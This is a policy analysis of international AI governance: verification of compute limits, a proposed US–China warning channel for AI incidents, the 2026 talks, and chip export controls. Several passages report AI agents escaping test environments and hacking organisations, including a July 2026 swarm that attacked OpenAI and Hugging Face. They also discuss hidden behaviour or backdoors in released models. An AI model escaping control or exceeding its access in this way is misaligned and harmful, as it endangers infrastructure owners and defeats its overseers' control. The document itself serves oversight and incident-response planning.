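Intelligence agencies can monitor a state without its permission, and they may be the only ones able to find an AI project that its government has never declared. Under arms control treaties from the 1970s to New START, each side accepted monitoring by satellites and other national technical means and agreed not to interfere with it. The main weakness of relying on intelligence is that an agency may be unable to show others its evidence without exposing its source, so countries with small agencies would have to trust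 a larger power's word.

Nobody knows how well these three layers would work against a determined state, which could limit a secret project to a few people it trusts and watches closely. The layers also become weaker as AI systems take over research and engineering, although a secret project would still need people to build and maintain its data centre.

### Why independent layers matter

Suppose three layers of verification each catch half of all breaches, independently of the others. All three would miss 12.5% of breaches (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), so together they would catch 87.5%.

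The three layers catch fewer breaches if they share a weakness. For example, a single fault, such as a flaw in a computer that processes all their data, might disable all three in one breach out of five. If each layer still catches half of all breaches overall, it must catch 62.5% of those that occur while it is working, and together the layers catch 76%. If all three always missed the same breaches, they would catch no more than one layer would.

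Baker and colleagues combine layers of verification that depend on different things, so that one failure doesn't defeat them all. A chip maker's mistake can ruin a check that relies on chip security without affecting a power meter from another supplier. Staff reports depend on neither, and they can protect the technical layers because tampering with thousands of devices would require people who might report it. Two sensors that rely on the same recording of permitted work would add much less protection than two independent checks.

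An extra check helps only with the breaches it covers. Three excellent checks on declared chips do not help find a hidden site, so a government with limited money should usually strengthen the weakest of the four parts before adding another check to a strong one.

### From a doubt to a response

More layers of verification also produce more false alarms. If three independent layers each wrongly flag 5% of honest sites in a year, about 14% of honest sites will be flagged at least once. An agreement therefore needs steps between noticing something odd and declaring a breach.

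If the meters at one data centre showed more work than its declared jobs should require, inspectors would first ask the operator to explain. The operator might say that a job had crashed and restarted. Inspectors could check that answer against the network records, re-run part of the job and interview the engineers on duty. If doubts remained, Baker and colleagues suggest demanding closer monitoring of the site, a temporary shutdown of the cluster or a partial penalty.

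Governments may hesitate to take even the early steps. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever used this power. An AI agreement could make some investigations automatic once the unexplained chip-hours passed a set level, so no government would have to make an accusation first.

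If inspectors confirm a breach, they have to find out who was responsible. Baker and colleagues propose requiring governments and cloud companies to report breaches they discover. If a government promptly reports a breach by one of its own companies, it probably was not involved, but a government that stays silent about a large breach becomes a suspect. The other side could impose sanctions, restrict chip sales, or stop complying itself. These responses would hurt both sides, so they are most useful as threats that nobody has to carry out.

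Some proposed chips would stop working unless the authorities kept renewing a digital licence. Refusing to renew it could end a breach quickly, but few states would let a rival switch off their data centres. A licence that needed approval from several governments would be less threatening, although Ansari found no detailed design for one.

### Research that needs little computing

The sample rule covers large training runs, but discoveries from small experiments can reduce the computing that a dangerous model needs, so that a later training run stays below the limit. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that needed fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could find all clusters that small.

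Researchers have to test many ideas at a larger scale to learn whether the ideas work, and those tests are easier to detect. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, and Scher puts their number at thousands to tens of thousands. A treaty that restricted research could place auditors in the leading laboratories, as the American nuclear regulator has done at power plants since 1978, but checking compliance would require monitoring people's ideas and conversations much more closely than a limit on training does. AI systems are also taking over more of this research, and copies of a small model are harder to find than people.

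### Rules about how states use AI

An agreement might also limit how states use finished models, which may need only a few chips to run. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Those activities would include running a service with millions of users, but not running one copy of a model to help a small team of hackers.

Harack and colleagues rated several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them today and after five years of serious effort. They concluded that rules on computing in data centres are not verifiable today but would be after five years. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, the rating rose only from "very limited" to "limited". A drone carries its own computer, and armed forces are unlikely to let a rival examine it.

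### Cost and lead time

The five-year estimate assumes a much larger effort than governments and donors had begun when Baker and colleagues wrote. They knew of $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one family of hardware checks, and of a funder that expected to give another $2 million to $10 million in 2025. A full system might need a sensor or tap for every AI chip in a data centre, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but would leave more chip-hours unexplained.

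Inspectors can track chips today because so few factories make them, but China is trying to build its own supply chain. Ansari warns that better verification devices may not be ready before this advantage disappears.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that governments in a hurry can often make up for missing technology by allowing more physical access. To check compliance with the sample rule, they could move large training runs to a few sites, station inspectors there permanently, count the chips by hand and start a whistleblower programme. This would expose more secrets than a mature technical system would, and intelligence agencies would still have to do most of the searching for hidden sites.

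## Setting up a warning channel for AI incidents

A warning channel is an agreed way for one government to tell another quickly about an AI incident, such as an agent that has escaped its operators' control and entered computers abroad. Governments that are years away from inspecting each other's data centres can still open one, because it requires hardly any trust. It doesn't limit either side's technology, and if the partner never uses it, a state loses little more than the cost of a duty office.

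When Washington proposed an alert system in September 2026, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the two sides did not need strategic mutual trust first, only an acknowledgement that they shared vulnerabilities. George Chen, the consultant, told the same reporters that anything substantive would come only after the two sides had built mutual trust. Both can be right, because Chen was looking ahead to more sensitive subjects, such as AI weapons and distillation (training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities).

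### Why believe a warning, and why send one

States need more trust to use the channel than to open it. Suppose State A tells State B that an AI agent from A has got into the software that runs B's power grid, and that nobody in A intended this. B needs a different amount of trust in A to believe each of these two claims.

The first claim is that there is an intruder. If B disconnects the affected machines over a false alarm, it loses, say, 1. If it ignores a true warning, it loses 19. B should disconnect them if it thinks the chance that the warning is true is more than 1/(1 + 19), or 5%.

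The second claim is that the incident was an accident. Suppose that excusing a real attack would do B 12 units of harm, while punishing A for an accident would do B 8. B should then hold back only if it thinks the probability of an accident is above 12/(12 + 8), or 60%. B can therefore act on the first claim even if it barely trusts A, but it needs evidence for the second.

A can send some of that evidence with the warning. If A reveals which passwords the agent stole and which flaw it used, B can shut the agent out. A state preparing an attack would lose its own way in by revealing these details, so the disclosure is evidence that A isn't preparing one. It is not proof, since an attacker could give up one way in and keep another.

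A also needs a reason to send the warning, because doing so will embarrass it and may lead to claims for damages. Suppose the harm to A from warning B is 4 units, and the harm from being caught after staying silent is 10. A gains by warning B only if it thinks B has more than a 40% chance of tracing the agent. If B promised to be more lenient with states that report promptly, and this halved the harm from warning, the threshold would fall to 20%.

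The Soviet Union did not at first disclose the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 26, 1986. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later, and Moscow had to admit what had happened. That September, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. An incident involving an AI agent leaves no fallout, so a government may think it has a better chance of keeping it quiet.

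### Designing the channel

The governments first have to agree on what counts as an incident. If the definition is too broad, urgent messages will get lost among routine ones, and if it is too narrow, officials will have an excuse to say nothing. A scale with a deadline for each level would help. For example:

| What has happened | First message |
|---|---|
| An AI system is active without permission in the other country's power, water, hospital, financial or military networks | Within 1 hour |
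| An AI agent has escaped control and may have crossed the border | Within 6 hours |
| Someone has stolen the weights of a model with dangerous abilities | Within 24 hours |
| An agent escaped its test environment but did no harm abroad | At the next regular meeting |

Each end of the channel needs staff at all hours who can reach both technical experts and senior officials. Getting information to them is harder. AI incidents usually begin in companies, and Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the American proposal left out the private sector. A company may not know what its models have done. German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* notes that Anthropic discovered only afterwards that its models had compromised three organisations in July 2026. Each country would therefore need to require its developers to report a suspected escape to the duty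 office at once.

The first message should go out before anyone knows the cause. It could follow a fixed form that states which systems are affected, when the problem began, what the sender has done about it and what the sender does not yet know. Officials will write more freely if they can correct the message later without penalty.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, suggests "selective sharing". According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he would begin with limited information about incidents of concern, some of it already public, and share more over time. In an emergency, the receiver needs whatever helps to stop the agent, such as the addresses it is using, but not the model's weights or training methods. B should also be free to acknowledge a warning without describing the damage, because confirming that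 the agent reached a particular substation would reveal something about B's grid to A.

AI can now imitate voices and faces, so recognizing an official on a call is weak evidence of who is calling. Written messages are safer if both sides have exchanged encryption keys in person and can confirm a message by a second route. The keys help the recipient verify who sent a message, but not whether it is true. The channel's equipment should also be separate from any network that a runaway AI agent could reach.

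Finally, the governments should agree on what happens after an alert. They could require the receiver to acknowledge it within 15 minutes and the sender to provide a full report within a month. An alert should not count as an admission of legal liability. A promise to consult before responding, unless the damage is still spreading, would be safer than a promise never to retaliate, which a state could exploit by disguising attacks as accidents.

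### An agent in the power grid

Suppose a company in State A is testing an agent that finds faults in computer networks. The agent escapes its test environment and gets into the software that controls substations in State B.

| Time | Without a channel | With a channel |
|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | The agent enters B's grid software | The agent enters B's grid software |
| 02:00 | B's engineers see an intruder from A; the company notices that its agent has escaped | B's engineers see an intruder from A; the company notices that its agent has escaped |
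| 02:30 | The company's lawyers discuss whether to tell anyone | The company alerts A's duty office |
| 03:00 | B's generals conclude that A is preparing to cut the power | A warns B and lists the passwords that the agent stole |
| 03:15 | B's leaders ask for ways to respond | B acknowledges the warning and cancels the passwords |
| 04:00 | B breaks into A's grid so that it can retaliate | The company shuts down the agent's servers, and the activity stops |
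| 06:00 | A finds B's intruders and thinks the attack is unprovoked | B searches for other ways in and asks for a full report |

Without the channel, neither state knows what the other has seen, which is the misunderstanding that Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe. With it, B can check A's account against its own records and see whether the activity stops when A says it will. If the account matches and the activity stops on time, it is more likely that the incident was an accident, although A might also have called off a real attack.

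The channel would help less if the company noticed nothing until noon, or if the agent had copied itself to servers in a third country. A could not switch off those servers, and the third country might not have a duty office to call.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share open-weight models. Lim and Kok put the swarm at 700 agents acting autonomously. A Chinese open-weight model helped to contain the intrusion. Because anyone can run such a model on their own machines, using it did not require China's permission or any contact with Beijing.

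The German Marshall Fund lists Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Google's Gemini among the models that later acted outside the intended limits of safety tests. The US and Chinese governments therefore both have incidents they might need to report, and both would want to hear about the other's.

They have since stressed different lessons. In the week of the September summit, OpenAI called on governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing threats and vulnerabilities, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Bessent, the American treasury secretary, has backed a channel with China, but in November he also called the American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. Xi has called for joint efforts to prevent AI misuse.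 Chinese developers can add that an open-weight model from China helped to defend an American company, though American officials can reply that attackers can download it too.

### What earlier channels did and failed to do

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a hotline in June 1963. They chose a teleprinter link because written messages leave less room for mistranslation and give leaders time to think. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators exchanged test messages around the clock.

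The hotline proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to help the ship, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake their flight for an attack.

The hotline also failed at times, as when a Finnish farmer cut the cable with his plough. A more serious problem was that an authentic message could still be untrue. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used the hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, although they had just killed that government's leader.

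The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea dealt with smaller and more frequent dangers. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The two navies agreed on signals, banned mock attacks and met every year to review recent incidents. The meetings let officers settle complaints without involving their leaders, and dangerous encounters became less common. But the agreement did not settle where ships had the right to sail. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea. A similar yearly review would suit incidents in which AI agents escape their test environments, but it would not stop a government from using an agent deliberately.

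Channels between Washington and Beijing have often failed because nobody answered. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. On February 4, 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, for a secure call. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

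The equipment was working in 2023, but Beijing withheld contact in protest. It had done the same in August 2022, when it cancelled several military talks after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. A channel between the two countries is therefore most likely to fail when relations are at their worst. Written alerts between technical duty offices would reduce this risk, because a warning would arrive even if ministers refused to talk, and engineers could act on it in the meantime.

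### The official talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another round.

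The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. The Next Web reported that he confirmed AI guardrails and NVIDIA's H200 chips had been on the agenda, but it saw this as more of a procedural signal than a new policy. Lim and Kok report that the leaders discussed an official dialogue on AI but did not formalise it. Fudan University (2026) was more positive, crediting the meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. Asia Times (2026) reported that by July, Chinese state media and commentators were saying that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

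Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York on September 20. Afterwards Bessent said the dialogue now existed and that he had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Trump and Xi endorsed both ideas in Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' almost identical statements. The governments' accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on November 19 differ much more.

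| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel, September | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Guardrails, Shenzhen | Trump: he and Xi agreed that guardrails were good | No mention of guardrails; Xi called for coordination against safety risks |
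| Military decisions, Shenzhen | Bessent: the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved | No mention of military decisions; Xi said AI should always remain under human control |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both countries had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese statement does not use it. The wording could matter because many researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI far more capable than people. An official who wanted to avoid sending a warning could argue that an ordinary runaway agent did not qualify.

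Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports Trump's remark about guardrails but not what the guardrails would be. Bessent gave two different rules when he described the military understanding. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A commander who let AI choose the target of a small drone strike would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

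### What is still undefined

In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what the two sides would tell each other. The later statements answer neither question. They also do not name the offices that will staff the channel, set a response time or mention any duty on companies to report.

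It is also unclear whether the channel is open. Bessent said in November that the two countries were still setting it up so that either could promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

The promised November exchange may have been very short. Yonhap understood the White House to mean the Shenzhen meeting. Ng reports that this meeting lasted an hour and also covered trade, Iran and Taiwan. Chan had hoped November would produce a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving cross-border incidents, but the public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting describe neither.

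Another gap concerns military systems. In September the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an AI-controlled drone strayed across a border, officials would need to know whether to use the military line or the AI channel, and the safest rule would be to use both.

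Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. AsiaOne lists only trade issues as unfinished business for that meeting: tariff cuts on $30 billion of imports and the future of a tariff truce, which Ng says runs until January 10, 2027. Bessent said he was approaching the summit with "a very realistic point of view". The leaders could still make progress on the warning channel by naming a duty office in each country and setting a date for the first test message.

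### Whether the talks are worth having

Sceptics argue that such talks give leaders prestige and time while restraining neither side. The three-way summit in Shenzhen supports the point about prestige. Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with their declaration. Jonathan Eyal, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Reuters that Putin had nevertheless "gained credibility". An AI dialogue could similarly let two governments look responsible while their companies keep racing.

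There is less evidence that the talks have gained time. Washington tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, so the dialogue had evidently not led it to wait. Harjani expects little change in the competition between the two countries, and Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that their rivalry makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

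Supporters of a warning channel want it to keep an accident from turning into a conflict while the AI race continues. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, told a Brookings event that arms control was the wrong framework for AI at this stage. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace hoped for something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. He suggested technical exchanges on how to build test environments that AI agents cannot escape, which could make warnings less necessary.

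A more serious danger is that leaders will cite the channel as a reason not to agree on limits. Outsiders can guard against this by judging the channel on its performance. Test messages answered within minutes, including at night and during a diplomatic quarrel, would show that it works. The best evidence of trust would be if one government warned the other about a problem with its own country's AI before the other had noticed it.

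## Trading chips, models and research under partial trust

Selling AI technology abroad takes more trust than responding to a foreign government's warning, because a chip or model that reaches the wrong user may be impossible to get back. People who say that trust supports innovation usually mean this kind of trade. A supplier that believes its buyer won't pass chips to a hostile army or copy a rented model can sell more, share better technology and spend less on checks. The extra sales pay for research, and the buyer gets tools it couldn't make itself.

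The buyer also needs to trust the supplier. A company that expects to lose its supplier will order less and put money into a substitute, even if the substitute will be worse for years. Distrust can therefore cause some innovation as well as prevent it, and its effect on the supplier may differ from its effect on the buyer.

### What happened to research when trust fell

The best evidence comes from science. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began investigating scientists' foreign ties. That same year, the Department of Justice started its China Initiative, a campaign against economic spying.

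Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, found that the NIH investigations harmed scientists' output. In the working-paper version, Jia and Roberts examined the publications of more than 113,000 scientists from 2015 to 2021. Those who had earlier worked with partners in China became less productive than those whose foreign partners were elsewhere, especially when papers counted for more if other scientists cited them often. The gap was widest in fields with a lot of NIH money and many American–Chinese projects. Scientists who were not under investigation also changed course. In interviews, some said they felt they had to choose between American grants and Chinese colleagues, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*

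In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) matched 6,926 scientists in the United States who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign collaborators were all from other countries. After 2019, the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the comparison would predict. By the end of 2021, 92% of the first group were still publishing, compared with 95% of the second. Many in the first group switched to new topics, which protected the funding of senior scientists and of those in less sensitive fields, but not of scientists of Asian descent.

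The United States seems to have borne most of the measured loss. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) found in *Building a Wall Around Science* that ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8 to 11% less productive, with no similar fall among researchers in China. They concluded that formal policy could not explain the whole pattern and that perceived hostility had frightened people away.

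These studies compare groups with more and less exposure to China, so anything else that disrupted ties with China in those years, such as its long pandemic border closure, could account for part of the difference. They also measure only the harm from the investigations, such as fewer published papers, and not how many secrets the investigations protected.

*The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) looked at China's scientific output as a whole and found that the share of Chinese papers with a foreign co-author fell in every field after 2018, but least in fields with military uses. The drop was 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, physics and engineering, and 8 to 24 in psychology, nursing and dentistry. If security rules had been driving the change, the sensitive fields should have lost most. Wagner's figures also imply that the number of papers with foreign co-authors rose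 from about 140,000 in 2018 to 230,000 in 2025, and that their share shrank only because the number of purely Chinese papers grew faster.

Both sets of findings can be right. Wagner counts partners from every country, so a Chinese laboratory that replaced an American partner with a German one would look unchanged. Distrust could have substantially harmed American science while Chinese scientists found other partners. Collaboration on the American side also fell only modestly. *International Research Collaboration Supported by the U.S. National Institutes of Health* reports that the share of NIH-funded papers with a foreign co-author fell from 34.1% in 2018 to 31.9% in 2023.

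All of this concerns falling trust. Restoring trust might bring gains that are smaller and slower than the losses, since a scientist who has emigrated or retrained has little reason to return to their old country or field when relations improve.

There is less evidence about trade. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2024 that American companies lost about $130 billion in stock market value when their Chinese customers came under export controls. These suppliers also dropped some Chinese customers that no rule covered, and the economists found no sign that they found replacements in friendlier countries. This supports the first half of the claim about trust, that suppliers sell less when trust falls, but it doesn't show how much innovation the lost sales would have paid for.

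### How rules express partial trust

A government can usually allow some sales and block others. American chip rules treat some countries, owners, data centres and uses as more trustworthy than others.

| What the rule looks at | Example |
|---|---|
| Country of delivery | Sales to China need a licence |
| Owner's home country | So do sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad |
| Individual data centre | Since 2024, a site that passes a review can receive chips without a licence for each order |
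| Power of the chip | China can apply for NVIDIA's H200 but not for anything better |
| Quantity | China's share may not exceed half of what American customers receive |
| Remote customer | Since November 2026, a data centre abroad needs a licence to serve Chinese companies on a large scale |

The rule about owners dates from 2023. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that officials had to confirm it this May because companies were unsure whether it still applied after a later rule was withdrawn. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) set up the scheme for individual sites, which comes closest to ordinary trust. The operator earns trust once and keeps it by recording its chip stock and reporting twice a year.

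The H200 rule shows how many conditions a government may attach to a sale when it trusts the buyer very little. Until January 2026, American officials presumed they would refuse sales of H200 chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with a case-by-case review. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay chips for American customers. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports (2026)* adds that the chips would presumably incur a 25% tariff when they entered the United States for testing.

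Few Chinese companies have taken up the offer. AsiaOne reported that Bessent said in November there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200 because China was trying to build its own chips. Low orders would be expected if buyers think Washington may change its policy again, but the price and the conditions could also have put them off. Bessent also has an interest in presenting the policy as firm.

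The November 2026 rule closed a gap in the older ones. In 2009 and again in 2014, American officials had decided that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore legally use the same chip in Malaysia over the internet. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That limit equals roughly 760 H200s, at about 15,800 units each. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, that many chips would need about a year to reach the sample limit of 10²⁵ operations.

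Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to one data centre or to several that work as a unit. If a Chinese company rented 700 chips from each of ten unconnected providers, none of the providers would exceed the limit, and they might not know about one another.

The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". American companies with data centres there are exempt if the exporters file regular reports. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. The suspicion has some basis, since Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 after an American investigation into whether the Chinese developer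 DeepSeek had got round the controls (WorldECR, 2025). But the exemption depends on where a company has its headquarters, so an honest Malaysian operator has to apply for a licence while an American competitor in the same country is exempt as long as the reports are filed.

### Pax Silica and the Chinese alternative

Governments can also express trust by forming groups of preferred suppliers. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories to its non-binding declaration after a summit in June 2026, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU. Pax Silica's most practical project so far is a digital record of where goods come from and who has handled them, meant to speed chips and minerals through customs. The State Department plans to try it first in Panama's ports and has offered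 grants of $1 million to $50 million.

The attraction for a third country is faster access to the best chips and perhaps some investment, but membership doesn't guarantee either. Singapore signed the declaration in December 2025 and was on the list of diversion risks eleven months later. The supply of models is uncertain too. Cameron Kerry, one of Tanner's co-authors, argued in July 2026 that the Trump administration had hurt its own prospects of exporting American AI by placing an embargo on Anthropic's latest models.

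China makes a different offer. Its leading developers publish the weights of many of their models, and in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that no major Western democracy joined, and that Beijing presented the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". The organisation has done too little to judge so far, so the published models are the more substantial part of the offer.

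Suppose a middle-income country wants AI to help its hospitals read scans and write up notes. If it rents an American model, it gets excellent performance and the developer fixes faults as they appear, but the company or the American government can end the service. If it downloads a Chinese open-weight model, nobody can switch the model off, and patients' records can stay in the country. Downloading therefore requires less trust in how the supplier will behave later.

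Using a released model requires more trust in what the supplier has already done. The country can read every number in the file and not know whether the developer trained the model to behave differently in certain circumstances, because nobody can yet reliably find such hidden behaviour. The hospitals also need chips to run the model, and the best ones are American. Beijing cannot take back a model it has let a company release, but it could stop the company from releasing the next one.

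The country could reduce both kinds of dependence by designing its hospital software to work with several models and testing a replacement every year. The extra expense is a fair measure of what the lack of trust costs the country.

### Checking where chips go and who uses them

A seller that doubts its customers can check on them instead of refusing to sell. Avellar and Grunewald rated ten kinds of check that the United States could introduce within about a year. They relied on their own judgement, since most of the checks have not been tested against determined smugglers.

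| Check | Readiness | How well it resists evasion | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where are the chips?** | | | |
| Trace a sample through shipping documents | Fairly established | Low | None |
| Inspect the site | Established | High | High |
| Install cameras at the site | Fairly established | Medium | Moderate, during set-up |
| Direct a live video tour | Fairly established | Medium | Moderate |
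| Ask for random chips back | New | High | Moderate |
| Time the chips' replies to a signal | New | High | None |
| **Who is the customer?** | | | |
| Investigate the buyer's owners | Established | Medium | None |
| Audit the seller's investigations | Fairly established | Medium | None |
| **What are the chips doing?** | | | |
| Compare the declared use with the buyer's business | Fairly established | Low | None |
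| Audit how much computing each customer gets | New | Medium | Moderate |

Asking for chips back is a fairly simple way to check for smuggling. The agency would pick serial numbers at random, and the owner would have a day or two to send those chips to the nearest American embassy. If a buyer had smuggled away a tenth of its chips, a request for 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so the disruption would be small. However, embassies would need secure storage and staff who could spot a fake.

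Timing replies takes even less effort. Each advanced chip contains a secret key, so a server at a known place can send it a request that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds of the request, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to write the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Researchers have built a rough version for the H100, and NVIDIA is developing its own. In March 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exported chips to have some form of location check.

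A check like this could change the outcome of a licence application. Suppose a company in Johor, in southern Malaysia, wants 5,000 advanced chips. American officials think that selling to an honest buyer would bring the United States 1 unit of benefit and that losing the chips to China would do it 9 units of harm. They should approve the sale only if they are at least 90% sure of the buyer, because 9/(1 + 9) = 0.9. After the recent smuggling cases they are only 80% sure, so they refuse.

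Now suppose the company agrees to take the chips in ten batches of 500. Every chip must respond to a server in Johor within 5 milliseconds, and each batch ships only after all the chips in the previous one have done so. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 kilometres away, so a response from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. A buyer who smuggled the first batch there would be exposed before the second shipped. A more patient smuggler could still wait for all ten batches and then move everything, but say the likely loss from a dishonest buyer falls from 9 to 2. The officials then need to be only 67% sure that the company is honest. They are still 80% sure, so they can grant the licence without trusting the company any more than before.

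The check can't detect chips in a warehouse or on a ship, and someone who took control of the server could fake the results. Most importantly, a chip in Johor passes even if a Chinese company is renting it. Avellar and Grunewald finished their paper before the November rule, when remote use was mostly legal, and the checks they rate highest all verify location. The new rule depends on the weaker checks at the bottom of the table. Audits of how much computing each customer gets would help most, provided that cloud companies compared their records, as banks do to catch fraud.

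The export control agency also has only a small budget and old technology for this work, and Avellar and Grunewald think even the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would not be enough. They propose having accredited private auditors do much of the checking, but no system for accrediting them exists yet.

### The disputes of 2026 over models

Chips can at least be identified by serial number, but in disputes over models, neither side can easily prove its case. The fullest account of these disputes comes from Xiao, a Chinese scholar who wants the talks with Washington to succeed.

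One dispute concerns distillation. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in 2026, Silicon Valley was shocked by how close it came to the best American models. Some in Washington suspected that Chinese AI companies had made this progress by training on the answers of American models, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions against them. China's commerce ministry replied that such proposals showed double standards and "AI hegemonism".

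On the Chinese side, the national vulnerability database announced that it had found what it called a backdoor in Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and the Chinese technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. Calling the flaw a backdoor implies that somebody put it there on purpose, whereas most software has some accidental vulnerabilities that an attacker might use. Meanwhile, American officials restricted imports of advanced Chinese robots and considered extra security reviews for Chinese models.

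Strong performance alone doesn't prove distillation, because a talented team could have reached the same level independently. Even similar answers are weak evidence, because the web is now full of text written by American models, and any model trained on it will absorb some. Records of thousands of linked accounts asking systematic questions would be much better evidence. A technical description that outside experts could reproduce would settle whether Claude had the flaw, though probably not whether anyone intended it. Each government could ask for such evidence before acting, but according to Xiao, each has so far treated the other's accusation as another move in the competition.

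### Whether controls make AI safer

Supporters of export controls argue that a lead improves safety because American developers who are well ahead can spend some months testing a model without a rival overtaking them. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Critics answer that controls convince Beijing that talk of safety is a cover for holding China back, and so destroy the trust that a safety agreement would need. Xiao, more moderately, thinks a cycle of restrictions and responses could undermine the dialogue that both governments have agreed to hold.

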